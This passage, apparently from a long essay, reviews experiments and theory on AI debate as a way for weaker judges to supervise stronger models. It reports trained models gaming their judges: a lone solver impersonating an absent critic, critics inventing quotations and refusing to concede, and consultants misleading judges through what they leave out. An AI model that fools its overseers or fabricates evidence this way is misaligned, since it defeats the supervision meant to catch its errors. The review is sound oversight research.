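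Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's case. As a consultant defending the wrong answer, it misled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 people.

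| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% |

Debate closed a little over 60% of the model judge's gap between guessing and reading the story, and nearly all of the human judges' gap. However, the 89% ceiling for humans comes from an earlier study that chose its questions less strictly, so the true ceiling is probably higher.

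The model judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging, because training a model to win debates would make it more persuasive. But the debaters' developers had trained them to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

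Two years before the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, some of the same researchers tested debate without training the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used three tasks in which a text was hidden from the judge, and others in which nothing was hidden. The three were QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a set of graduate-level science questions for which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer.

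The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of different strengths served as judges. Three of the judges were more accurate with a debate than with no help, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did not improve. All four, including Gemma 7B, were most accurate when they read the text themselves. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though by less than in the earlier study.

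Kenton and colleagues also warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-text tasks, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges in these cases were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate.

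Overall accuracy is misleading here, however. A judge who believed everything this consultant claimed would be right 88% of the time and would never catch a mistake. Debate judges rejected more of the right answers but caught many more of the wrong ones. Catching wrong answers probably matters more in training, since a judge who always agrees rewards the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

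### One question, with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy, both with only human participants, on the same question about a story called "The Cool War." The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

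In the debate, the honest side began by quoting a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested and that "they've been framed by a fat little Russian." The dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Pashkov's statement seemed to settle the matter, and the judge put 70% on the wrong answer.

The honest debater then showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer but asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the decisive line, in which "Pashkov dropped the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" on the seat of a stolen car. The judge had asked the dishonest debater for more of the sale scene, so it had to quote a passage in which Pashkov pockets that invoice. By the end of the debate, the judge was at 99% for the right answer.

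In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer and repeatedly quoted the line about the United States, along with the sale and long stretches of the plot. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would quote for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest of the two Cubans but left out the complaint about the Russian and the invoice in the car, and called the other answer a "tough sell."

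The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the invoice was in neither. After 11 rounds, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and said the consultant might be hiding evidence.

The consultant's quotations from the sale were real, but they misled the judge because of what the consultant left out. Checking each quotation against the story could not have revealed the omissions, and the FBI's Woods files had the same weakness.

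Getting more text from the consultant doesn't seem to solve this problem. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did worse with the consultants. In about half of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of theirs.

Debates most often went wrong because the honest side, which could read the whole story, overlooked a good quotation or chose a poor one. This contributed to 46% of the mistaken debates in the first study and 67% in the second.

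### Whether the judge needs the arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contribute by running debates and consultancies in three versions. In the first, the models could only quote the story. In the second, they could only argue, without verified quotes. In the third, they could do both, as usual. GPT-4-Turbo played all the roles.

The judge was least accurate when it had only arguments, because a model with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it had only quotations, and adding arguments made it less accurate because they helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiments because they made the transcripts more natural for people to read.

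Human judges seem to rely on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate's accuracy on this task comes more from quote verification than from argument. They add that extra rounds did not help the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. If a judge does as well after the opening statements as after two rounds of replies, pointing out flaws in the opponent's case may contribute little, even though it is supposed to be the main advantage of debate.

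This criticism is serious, but it doesn't make the opponent unnecessary. Consultants also had verified quotes, and judges did worse with consultants than with debaters. Even in the quotes-only version, each side chose its own passages, so neither could keep the other's best evidence from the judge. The opponent probably helped mainly by searching the story for what the other side had left out.

Sometimes the judge also needs an explanation of what a quotation proves. One debate concerned a girl called Teena, who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The dishonest debater claimed that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike, and supported this with a verified quotation of him explaining them. The honest debater pointed out that this conversation takes place later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Without that explanation, the mother's question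 might have puzzled the judge.

### No answer key, but a complete record

Khan and colleagues describe their results as encouraging evidence for aligning models with debate "in the absence of ground truth," by which they mean without a list of correct answers. Their judges had no such list. The researchers also didn't need one to make the debaters more persuasive, because they used only judges' preferences between arguments. They selected their human judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without checking who was right.

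This is useful, because a method that needs an answer key can't supervise a model on questions nobody has answered. But the experiments had a record that both debaters accepted, the story itself, and all four conditions for catching an error were unusually favourable:

- The story covered the question. The researchers kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous.
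- Both debaters had the full text, at no cost.
- Each had instructions to win, and so a reason to look for passages that hurt the other side.
- The software confirmed quotations instantly.

Still, in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

The answer key to a question can contradict the text. In another debate from Michael and colleagues, the question was what two doctors in a story specialise in. The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown," and the answer key had "Unknown." In the story, they specialise in medicine and surgery. One debater quoted the passage and pointed out that both options were wrong, so the judge had to guess which mistake the question writer had made. The judge guessed "Unknown," and the researchers counted this as correct.

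A question can also have a label but no record. In the coin-flip example from the original debate proposal, an experimenter who has looked at the coin can mark the judge right or wrong, but the debaters have no evidence to show the judge. Hiding the answer key from a judge is therefore a poor test of how debate would work without a record. To test that, the experimenters would have to take away the debaters' verified quotes.

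The version with arguments alone came closest to this, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on things like trusted sources, experimental data and simulators. Their abstract mentions only the absence of ground truth, which gives a broader impression.

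### Hidden text as a stand-in for expertise

Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from the judge imitates the position of people who supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The experimenters also know the right answer, so they can measure how often the judge finds it.

Khan and colleagues also hid the story for practical reasons. In their earlier trials with nothing hidden, debate mostly failed to help. A judge who can work out the answer alone may ignore the debaters, but without the story the judge has to depend on them. Hiding the story also let the researchers use their most capable model as the judge while still giving it less information than the debaters.

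Kenton and colleagues object that hiding the text limits the judge artificially. They expect superhuman AI to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in what it has read. They also doubt that people supervising such systems would have anything like the quotation checker.

I find the distinction easiest to see in what happens after the honest debater produces the right passage.

 

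Once the judge of "The Cool War" sees the line about the invoice, the judge understands it as well as the debaters do, but a judge who lacks expertise may see the decisive step of a proof and still not know whether it is valid.

Some expert knowledge may not rest on a decisive passage. Michael and colleagues mention intuitions that experts form by seeing many examples and may be unable to justify briefly. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge that a model absorbed in training and cannot easily cite.

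The experiments therefore model a judge who lacks time better than one who lacks skill. Lack of time is still a common problem. A judge could read one of these stories in about 20 minutes, and would do better to read it than to follow a debate, but nobody can read a large company's internal messages in an afternoon.

Whether debate works on records of that size is an open question. The human debaters revealed 3.5% of a 5,000-word story, or about 175 words. The same share of a 10,000-page file would be 350 pages, so debaters would have to reveal a much smaller share, and the honest one could more easily miss the line that matters.

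## AI debate when nothing is hidden from the judge

In other experiments, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so neither side has a hidden passage to reveal. A debater can still help by pointing out something the judge overlooked or explaining a step the judge could not follow alone. This setup is closer to the position of people supervising an AI system more skilled than they are. The judge could also answer without help, so a debate is worth running only if the judge does better with it.

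### Questions without an article

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on five sets of questions that came with no article. The questions covered school mathematics, college subjects, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and formal logic. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the same four models as before served as judges.

Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate had little advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better alone. The researchers gave the most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were weaker than the debaters but still capable enough to judge them, and concluded that debate had a small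 benefit or none. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half were about logic puzzles, which state some made-up facts, such as "Fae is a cat," and ask what follows from them. The question contained everything the judge needed. In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

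The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in whatever way suited its answer. In one, no judge could have decided without verified information from outside the debate.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the language models acting as judges had too little practice at judging debates. Developers train and test these models mostly on answering questions directly, and seldom on deciding who won an argument.

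### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used newer models and a different format. A *proposer* writes its own answer to a problem. A *critic*, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees, and both then argue their case. A weaker judge labels the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer with no critic present. No model has to defend an answer it considers false, so this consultancy is harder for debate to beat than the earlier kind.

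The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. A program counted as right if it passed hidden tests, and a grid counted as right if it matched the hidden solution exactly.

The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with how many of the answers that deserve the label get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong." If three-quarters of the answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

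Debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
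| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from catching wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, the judge approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates.

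Elasky and colleagues argue that, for debate to work, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong than the judge is when reading the answer alone. The judge must also check the critic's objections rather than summarise them as testimony. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present.

### Two counterexamples

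One programming task required a program to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, with branch sizes that added up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected a request only if the total was smaller than the number of points. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved the program.

The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1. The judge then devised a test that neither debater had tried, with three points and a requested total of 3. The whole tree has size 3 and the two end points have size 1 each, so the total can't be below 5, yet the program accepted the request. The judge used the critic's objection to decide what to test, and confirmed it with simple arithmetic.

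In one task with the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly identified zero as an input that broke the program. The program should have printed 1 but would print 4. The critic mistakenly said it would print 0, but that output would also be wrong. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, though no such rule existed. It approved the program with 99% confidence, although it only had to follow three short lines of code to see the error.

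Checking by hand can also produce errors. One critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the faulty trace when the proposer pointed out the omission. Another misread a 6 in a grid as a 7. In a third case, both debaters agreed that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. The judge was instructed to look for a failing example of its own, which seems to have encouraged it to imagine one.

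### How far five pairings go

Elasky and colleagues warn that their explanation, based on only five pairings, is a hypothesis, "not a law established at scale." In every pairing, either both conditions held or neither did, so the results can't show whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain part of the difference. The checking rates come from a questionnaire that Claude Opus filled in after reading the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.

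The gain also depends heavily on the judge. For the larger Qwen models, giving the judge simpler instructions cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using a judge as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3, and doing both left 1.9 points, which was not significant. The gain shrank because the judge got better at marking answers without a critic, while the scores for debate hardly changed.

Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's verdicts in these tests. A judge who read only the answer and the critic's first statement did as well as one who read the whole debate. The shortest useful procedure would therefore be one answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

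### Training a model against a critic

Those experiments all used models that had already been trained. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues instead trained a model on the verdicts of debates about mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model acted as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not learn during the experiment.

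The solver trained with a critic answered 74.7% of new problems correctly at its peak. A solver trained with the same judge but no critic peaked at 72.6%, and one trained with an answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a fallible judge and training with an answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak really was higher than that of the solver trained without a critic, but they say this figure is overconfident because their method treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

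The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers consider it less important than what happened after the peak. The lone solver got worse as training continued, while the solver with a critic stayed near its best. Developers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but without one they would not know when to stop.

The lone solver fooled the judge partly by impersonating the other participants. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained impersonations such as "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the researchers' name for the critic, who was absent from this version. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

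That remark comes from a solution to the following puzzle. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might the remaining letters be typed after lunch? The judge agreed with the solver, who reasoned that letter 9 always comes first and that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities.

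A small counterexample refutes this. Suppose only letter 1 is left in the pile. The secretary might type 9 and then 1, 1 and then 9, or only 1 because 9 was finished before lunch. The solver had counted only one of these three orders. With *k* of the first seven letters left, there are *k* + 2 orders, and summing over every possible pile gives 704. A critic could have explained this counterexample to the judge in two sentences.

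In an algebra debate from later in training, the solver's answer depended on three positive numbers that multiply to 1 and add up to about 3.62. The critic objected that no three numbers could meet all the problem's conditions at that value. The judge confirmed that the numbers would all have to be equal, which would make each of them 1 and their sum 3. The judge tried for several pages to find the right answer and never did, but it could still reject the solver's answer because of this contradiction.

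The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flaw in the reasoning doesn't always settle that, because a solver can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds a flaw may then have to solve the whole problem to evaluate the answer, which takes away part of debate's advantage.

### Theorems that nobody could look up

In this experiment nobody had a search engine, a calculator or a library, so the judge could not look up a theorem to see whether it existed. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a rule to the judge's instructions. Solvers could use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but if a solution relied on a more advanced outside result without proving it in full, the judge was to count the solution as wrong. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that do not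 exist.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the party making the claim, as Judge Castel did when he ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to file copies of their cases. A proof is better evidence than a copy, because a judge can check its steps without trusting whoever wrote it. The rule also helps the critic, who can easily see when a proof is missing and point that out. Late in training, one of the critic's two main strategies was to point out steps that the solver had skipped or hadn't justified.

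Under this rule, a solver can lose even when it correctly cites a real theorem. The judge also has to decide which results count as advanced, and might accept an invented fact that sounds elementary. The solver trained alone faced the same rule and still learned to fool the judge, so the rule can't explain why training with a critic went better.

### Critics who exploit the judge

The critic had the same incentive to fool the judge as the solver did. A 150-word cap stopped it from winning by length, but Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also regret the cap, because a subtle error may take more words to explain.

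The standard instructions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic received more reward whenever the judge ruled against the solver, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, despite these instructions. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

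The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. The judge could see both the problem and the solution, so it could have checked the critic's claims against them. The quotation-checking software from the short-story debates would have exposed the invented quotations.

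Letting the solver reply to the critic helped this weakened judge, though it had made no difference for the stronger one. Both sides then resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts were more reliable.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic. It soon learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge changes its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably.

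Other researchers have had less success with a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in an experiment by Wells and colleagues became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

### Facts that the judge may not know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers a judge cannot check by redoing a calculation. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when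 in fact it restricted an existing market.

Judges first chose the statement they believed, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no shared text to quote from, so a judge could compare their claims only with each other and with what the judge already knew. The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment and balanced each version so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

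People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not significant. Language models gave mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
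| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that small, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

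Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Most of the judges probably knew the facts already from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be talked out of a right answer. To test the effect of false beliefs, the researchers also instructed some judges to hold them. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. These judges may have been following their instructions more than weighing the arguments.

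Combining several people's knowledge seems to help. When the researchers pooled individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Discussion had a worse effect on panels of copies of one model, where judges who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone held the wrong one. Voting can correct errors only when they differ from judge to judge.

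### Whether mathematics and code lack a record

Kenton and colleagues say their training experiment models situations where the truth is unavailable, because they did not use the answer key to set the rewards. But the key and the hidden tests for the programs still existed. In terms of the four conditions for catching an error, the record covered the claim, but the researchers let no one consult it during the debate.

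The experiments with mathematics and code could not completely cut off the judge's access to a record. A program's behaviour is a record, and a judge who traces the code for one input is consulting a small part of it. The rules of algebra are also a record, since both sides accept them and anyone can reapply them. Mathematics and code are therefore better described as having a record that is slow to consult than as having none. This fits the finding that debate did not help judges who skipped the working.

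The restriction also makes these experiments harder than real software work. A judge with a computer could have run the gpt-oss program on zero and seen it print 4. Bug bounties rely on this kind of test. But some proofs are too long, and some programs too large, for a judge to work through by hand. In those cases, a critic's pointer helps only if it leads to a part small enough to check.

The tests used as an answer key can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues examined BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, AI reviewers flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them wrong. In such a task, a critic can win by truthfully predicting that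 a good program will fail the test.

Grading by an answer key can also miss bad reasoning. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem, the proposer reached the right number through a step it had not justified, and the critic did not object. Both did well when judged by the answer key, even though the critic should have challenged the step.

Carro and colleagues' questions come closer to a setting without a record, because the judges could not work out the answers themselves. But the true statements were still published facts, so the researchers could score the judges. Elasky and colleagues hope eventually to use debate on research ideas and experimental designs, and Kenton and colleagues hope to use it on open-ended research and value judgments. Neither team has tested debate on these tasks, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from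 a merely plausible one.

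## What the mathematical results on adversarial argument assume

The debate experiments could only use questions with known answers, but a theorem can also cover unanswered questions if its assumptions hold. Economists have been proving theorems about opposed advocates since the 1980s, and computer scientists about AI debate since 2018. These results differ mainly in what the judge can check.

### Advocates who can prove the truth

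Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller knows the quality, and a buyer has to estimate it. The seller wants the estimate to be as high as possible, and can show a certificate that proves any true statement of the form "the quality is at least 3". Nobody can prove a false statement.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated judge may not need competition between interested parties, which is commonly believed to bring out all the relevant information. If quality runs from 1 to 4, a sceptical buyer can reason that a seller with quality 4 would prove it, so a seller who doesn't must have 3 or less. A seller with quality 3 would then prove "at least 3," and so on down, so a seller who proves nothing must have quality 1.

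A trusting buyer instead averages the quality levels that nobody has ruled out. The seller can exploit this unless a rival who wants a low estimate can prove statements such as "the quality is at most 2."

| Quality | What the seller proves | Sceptical buyer, no rival | Trusting buyer, no rival | Trusting buyer, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At least 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | At least 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
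| 2 | At least 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

If the buyer's estimate is too high, the rival gains by proving a lower maximum, and if it is too low, the seller gains by proving a higher minimum. The true estimate is the only one that neither can gain by changing, so even an unsophisticated buyer learns the truth.

The sceptical buyer has to know what the seller could have proved. Milgrom and Roberts require the buyer, who acts as the judge, to be well informed about the subject and about what the parties want. The judge in the consultancy on "The Cool War" was suspicious enough but did not know what the story contained.

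Competition doesn't help if the competitors want the same thing. Two firms that sell the same material would both keep quiet about a defect in it. The rival also needs the right kind of evidence. If certificates exist only for tests that a product has passed, nobody can prove "at most 2," and the trusting buyer's estimate goes back up to 3. The results also assume that nobody can prove a falsehood, which may not hold. In the Horizon trials, the Post Office had accounts that seemed to prove losses that never happened.

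### Advocates who can only talk

Now suppose there are no certificates, so the seller can say "4" and the rival can say "1" whatever the quality. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, one informed speaker advises a listener. The advice conveys some information if their interests are close enough, but it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

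When two speakers have exactly opposed interests, the listener learns nothing useful from them. At every quality level, the seller wants the highest estimate, the rival wants the lowest, and both have the same statements available, so they are always playing the same game. A game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a single value, which here is the average estimate when both sides play as well as they can. That average must therefore be the same at all four levels.

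The estimate can vary around this average only if the buyer is irrational. Let *q* be the quality and *e* the buyer's estimate, which for a rational buyer is the average of *q* given everything the buyer has heard. Then Var(*e*) = Cov(*e*, *q*), so the estimate varies only to the extent that it tracks the quality. But the average estimate is the same at every quality level, so Cov(*e*, *q*) and Var(*e*) are both zero, and the estimate stays at 2.5 whatever the speakers say. The debate about a hidden coin fails for the same reason.

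This result depends on the speakers disagreeing about everything. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite a 2002 paper by Marco Battaglini in which consulting several speakers helps even though nobody can verify what they say. The decisions in Battaglini's model have several dimensions, so a judge can rely on each speaker for the part where that speaker's interests match the judge's. In a winner-takes-all contest between two debaters, neither debater's interests match the judge's on any part of the decision.

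In many real disputes, people can lie but stand to lose something by it. A lawyer who cites an invented case, for example, risks a fine. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed speakers with conflicting interests who lose something by misreporting, but not enough to rule it out. The judge may then get conflicting advice and choose wrongly.

### How little proof is enough

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found conditions under which a judge who knows very little can reach full and correct conclusions from several self-interested parties, even though these parties can prove only some of what they know. The judge can follow the simple rule of believing any claim that no other party refutes.

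In the quality example, suppose the seller can prove nothing and the rival can rule out only one level, for example by proving that the quality is not 3. The buyer believes the seller's claim unless the rival refutes it, and after a refutation assumes that the quality is 1. If a seller with quality 2 claims 3, the rival refutes the claim and the buyer's estimate falls to 1. The seller does better by claiming 2, which the rival can't refute. The buyer therefore learns the true quality, although neither party could have proved it.

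*Partial Provability in Communication Games*, an earlier version of this work, includes trials and political debates among its examples. The bank in the New York foreclosure appeal was in much the same position as the rival. It could show that six cited cases did not exist without having to prove what foreclosure law said.

The judge's rule works only if the rival checks the record. In these models the parties already know the truth, so checking takes them no effort. In the California dog-custody case nobody checked, and the trial court accepted two invented cases.

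### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The economic models assume that a judge recognises a proof when they see it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 argument for debate concerns proofs that are too long for the judge to read. The argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) retell the argument in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, starting with a problem that has short proofs. The problem is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every rule in a given list. Finding such a setting may take extremely long, but an AI that has found one can show it to the judge, who only has to check it against the rules.

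The claim that White can force a win in a board game within 50 turns usually has no short proof, because a proof must include White's reply to every move Black might make. Two perfect players can settle the claim by playing one game, since White will win within 50 turns if and only if the claim is true. With 30 options per turn there are about 7 × 10⁷³ possible games, but the judge only has to check how one game ends.

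Debaters can settle a dispute about a long computation in a similar way. Suppose one debater says that a program outputs 1 after about a million steps, and the other denies it. The first must state what was in the program's memory halfway through. If the output is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and the opponent picks that half. They split that half again, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, such as "the program added 3 and 4 and stored 8," which the judge can check.

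The debaters have to write down the contents of the memory in each round, so the memory can't be too large, but the number of steps can be enormous. The result covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists call this class PSPACE.

The argument requires the judge to decide the last step correctly, whichever step that turns out to be. Suppose the judge believes that 7 × 8 is 54, and a correct program with a million steps multiplies 7 by 8 once. A judge who checked one random step would almost certainly check a different one. But a dishonest opponent can keep picking the half of the remaining steps that contains the multiplication, so the judge will make the mistake every time and the opponent will win.

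The judge's mistakes can also lead debaters to make more mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. For any number *d* above 1, they construct problems on which debaters make at most *d* mistakes in total if the judge is reliable, but *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as the number of wrong labels.

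On one constructed problem, opposed debaters can get half the answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Problems like this are artificial, so we can't infer from them how often opposition is harmful in practice.

### Human answers as the record

Arithmetic settles whether 7 × 8 is 54, but the last step of a debate about whether a news summary is fair may depend on human judgment. Theorists model this judgment as an *oracle*, a computer science term for a source that answers a question in a single step, with no account of how it finds the answer.

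Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in 2023, uses such an oracle. The task is a set of instructions, some of which require asking a person a question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the oracle could also be a search engine, a sensor or another program. The correct answer is whatever the instructions produce with the oracle's replies. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this treats human judgments as defining what is correct.

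One debater works through the instructions and estimates how likely each result is, for example that 70% of people would call a certain sentence misleading. The other debater can accept each estimate or stop the debate to dispute it. If it disputes one, the judge asks the same question many times and compares the answers with the estimate. Otherwise, the judge accepts the final result.

The judge has to settle only one step, however long the instructions are, but settling it can take a lot of work. The allowed error depends on *K*, which measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the outcome. With *K* = 1, the constants in Holland and colleagues' version of the protocol allow an error of 1/600, and a dispute about a human judgment takes about 20 million independent answers. Theorists often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so a practical version could probably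 use fewer answers.

The protocol is "doubly" efficient because neither the debaters nor the judge needs enormous computing power. But the first debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to documenting how and why every piece of a large program works.

If people share a false belief, the false answer counts as correct under a theorem of this kind. If the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment had served as the oracle before reading a debate, they would have endorsed the false statement more often than not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they would like to see protocols that reduce the effect of systematic human errors.

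### Flaws that neither side can find

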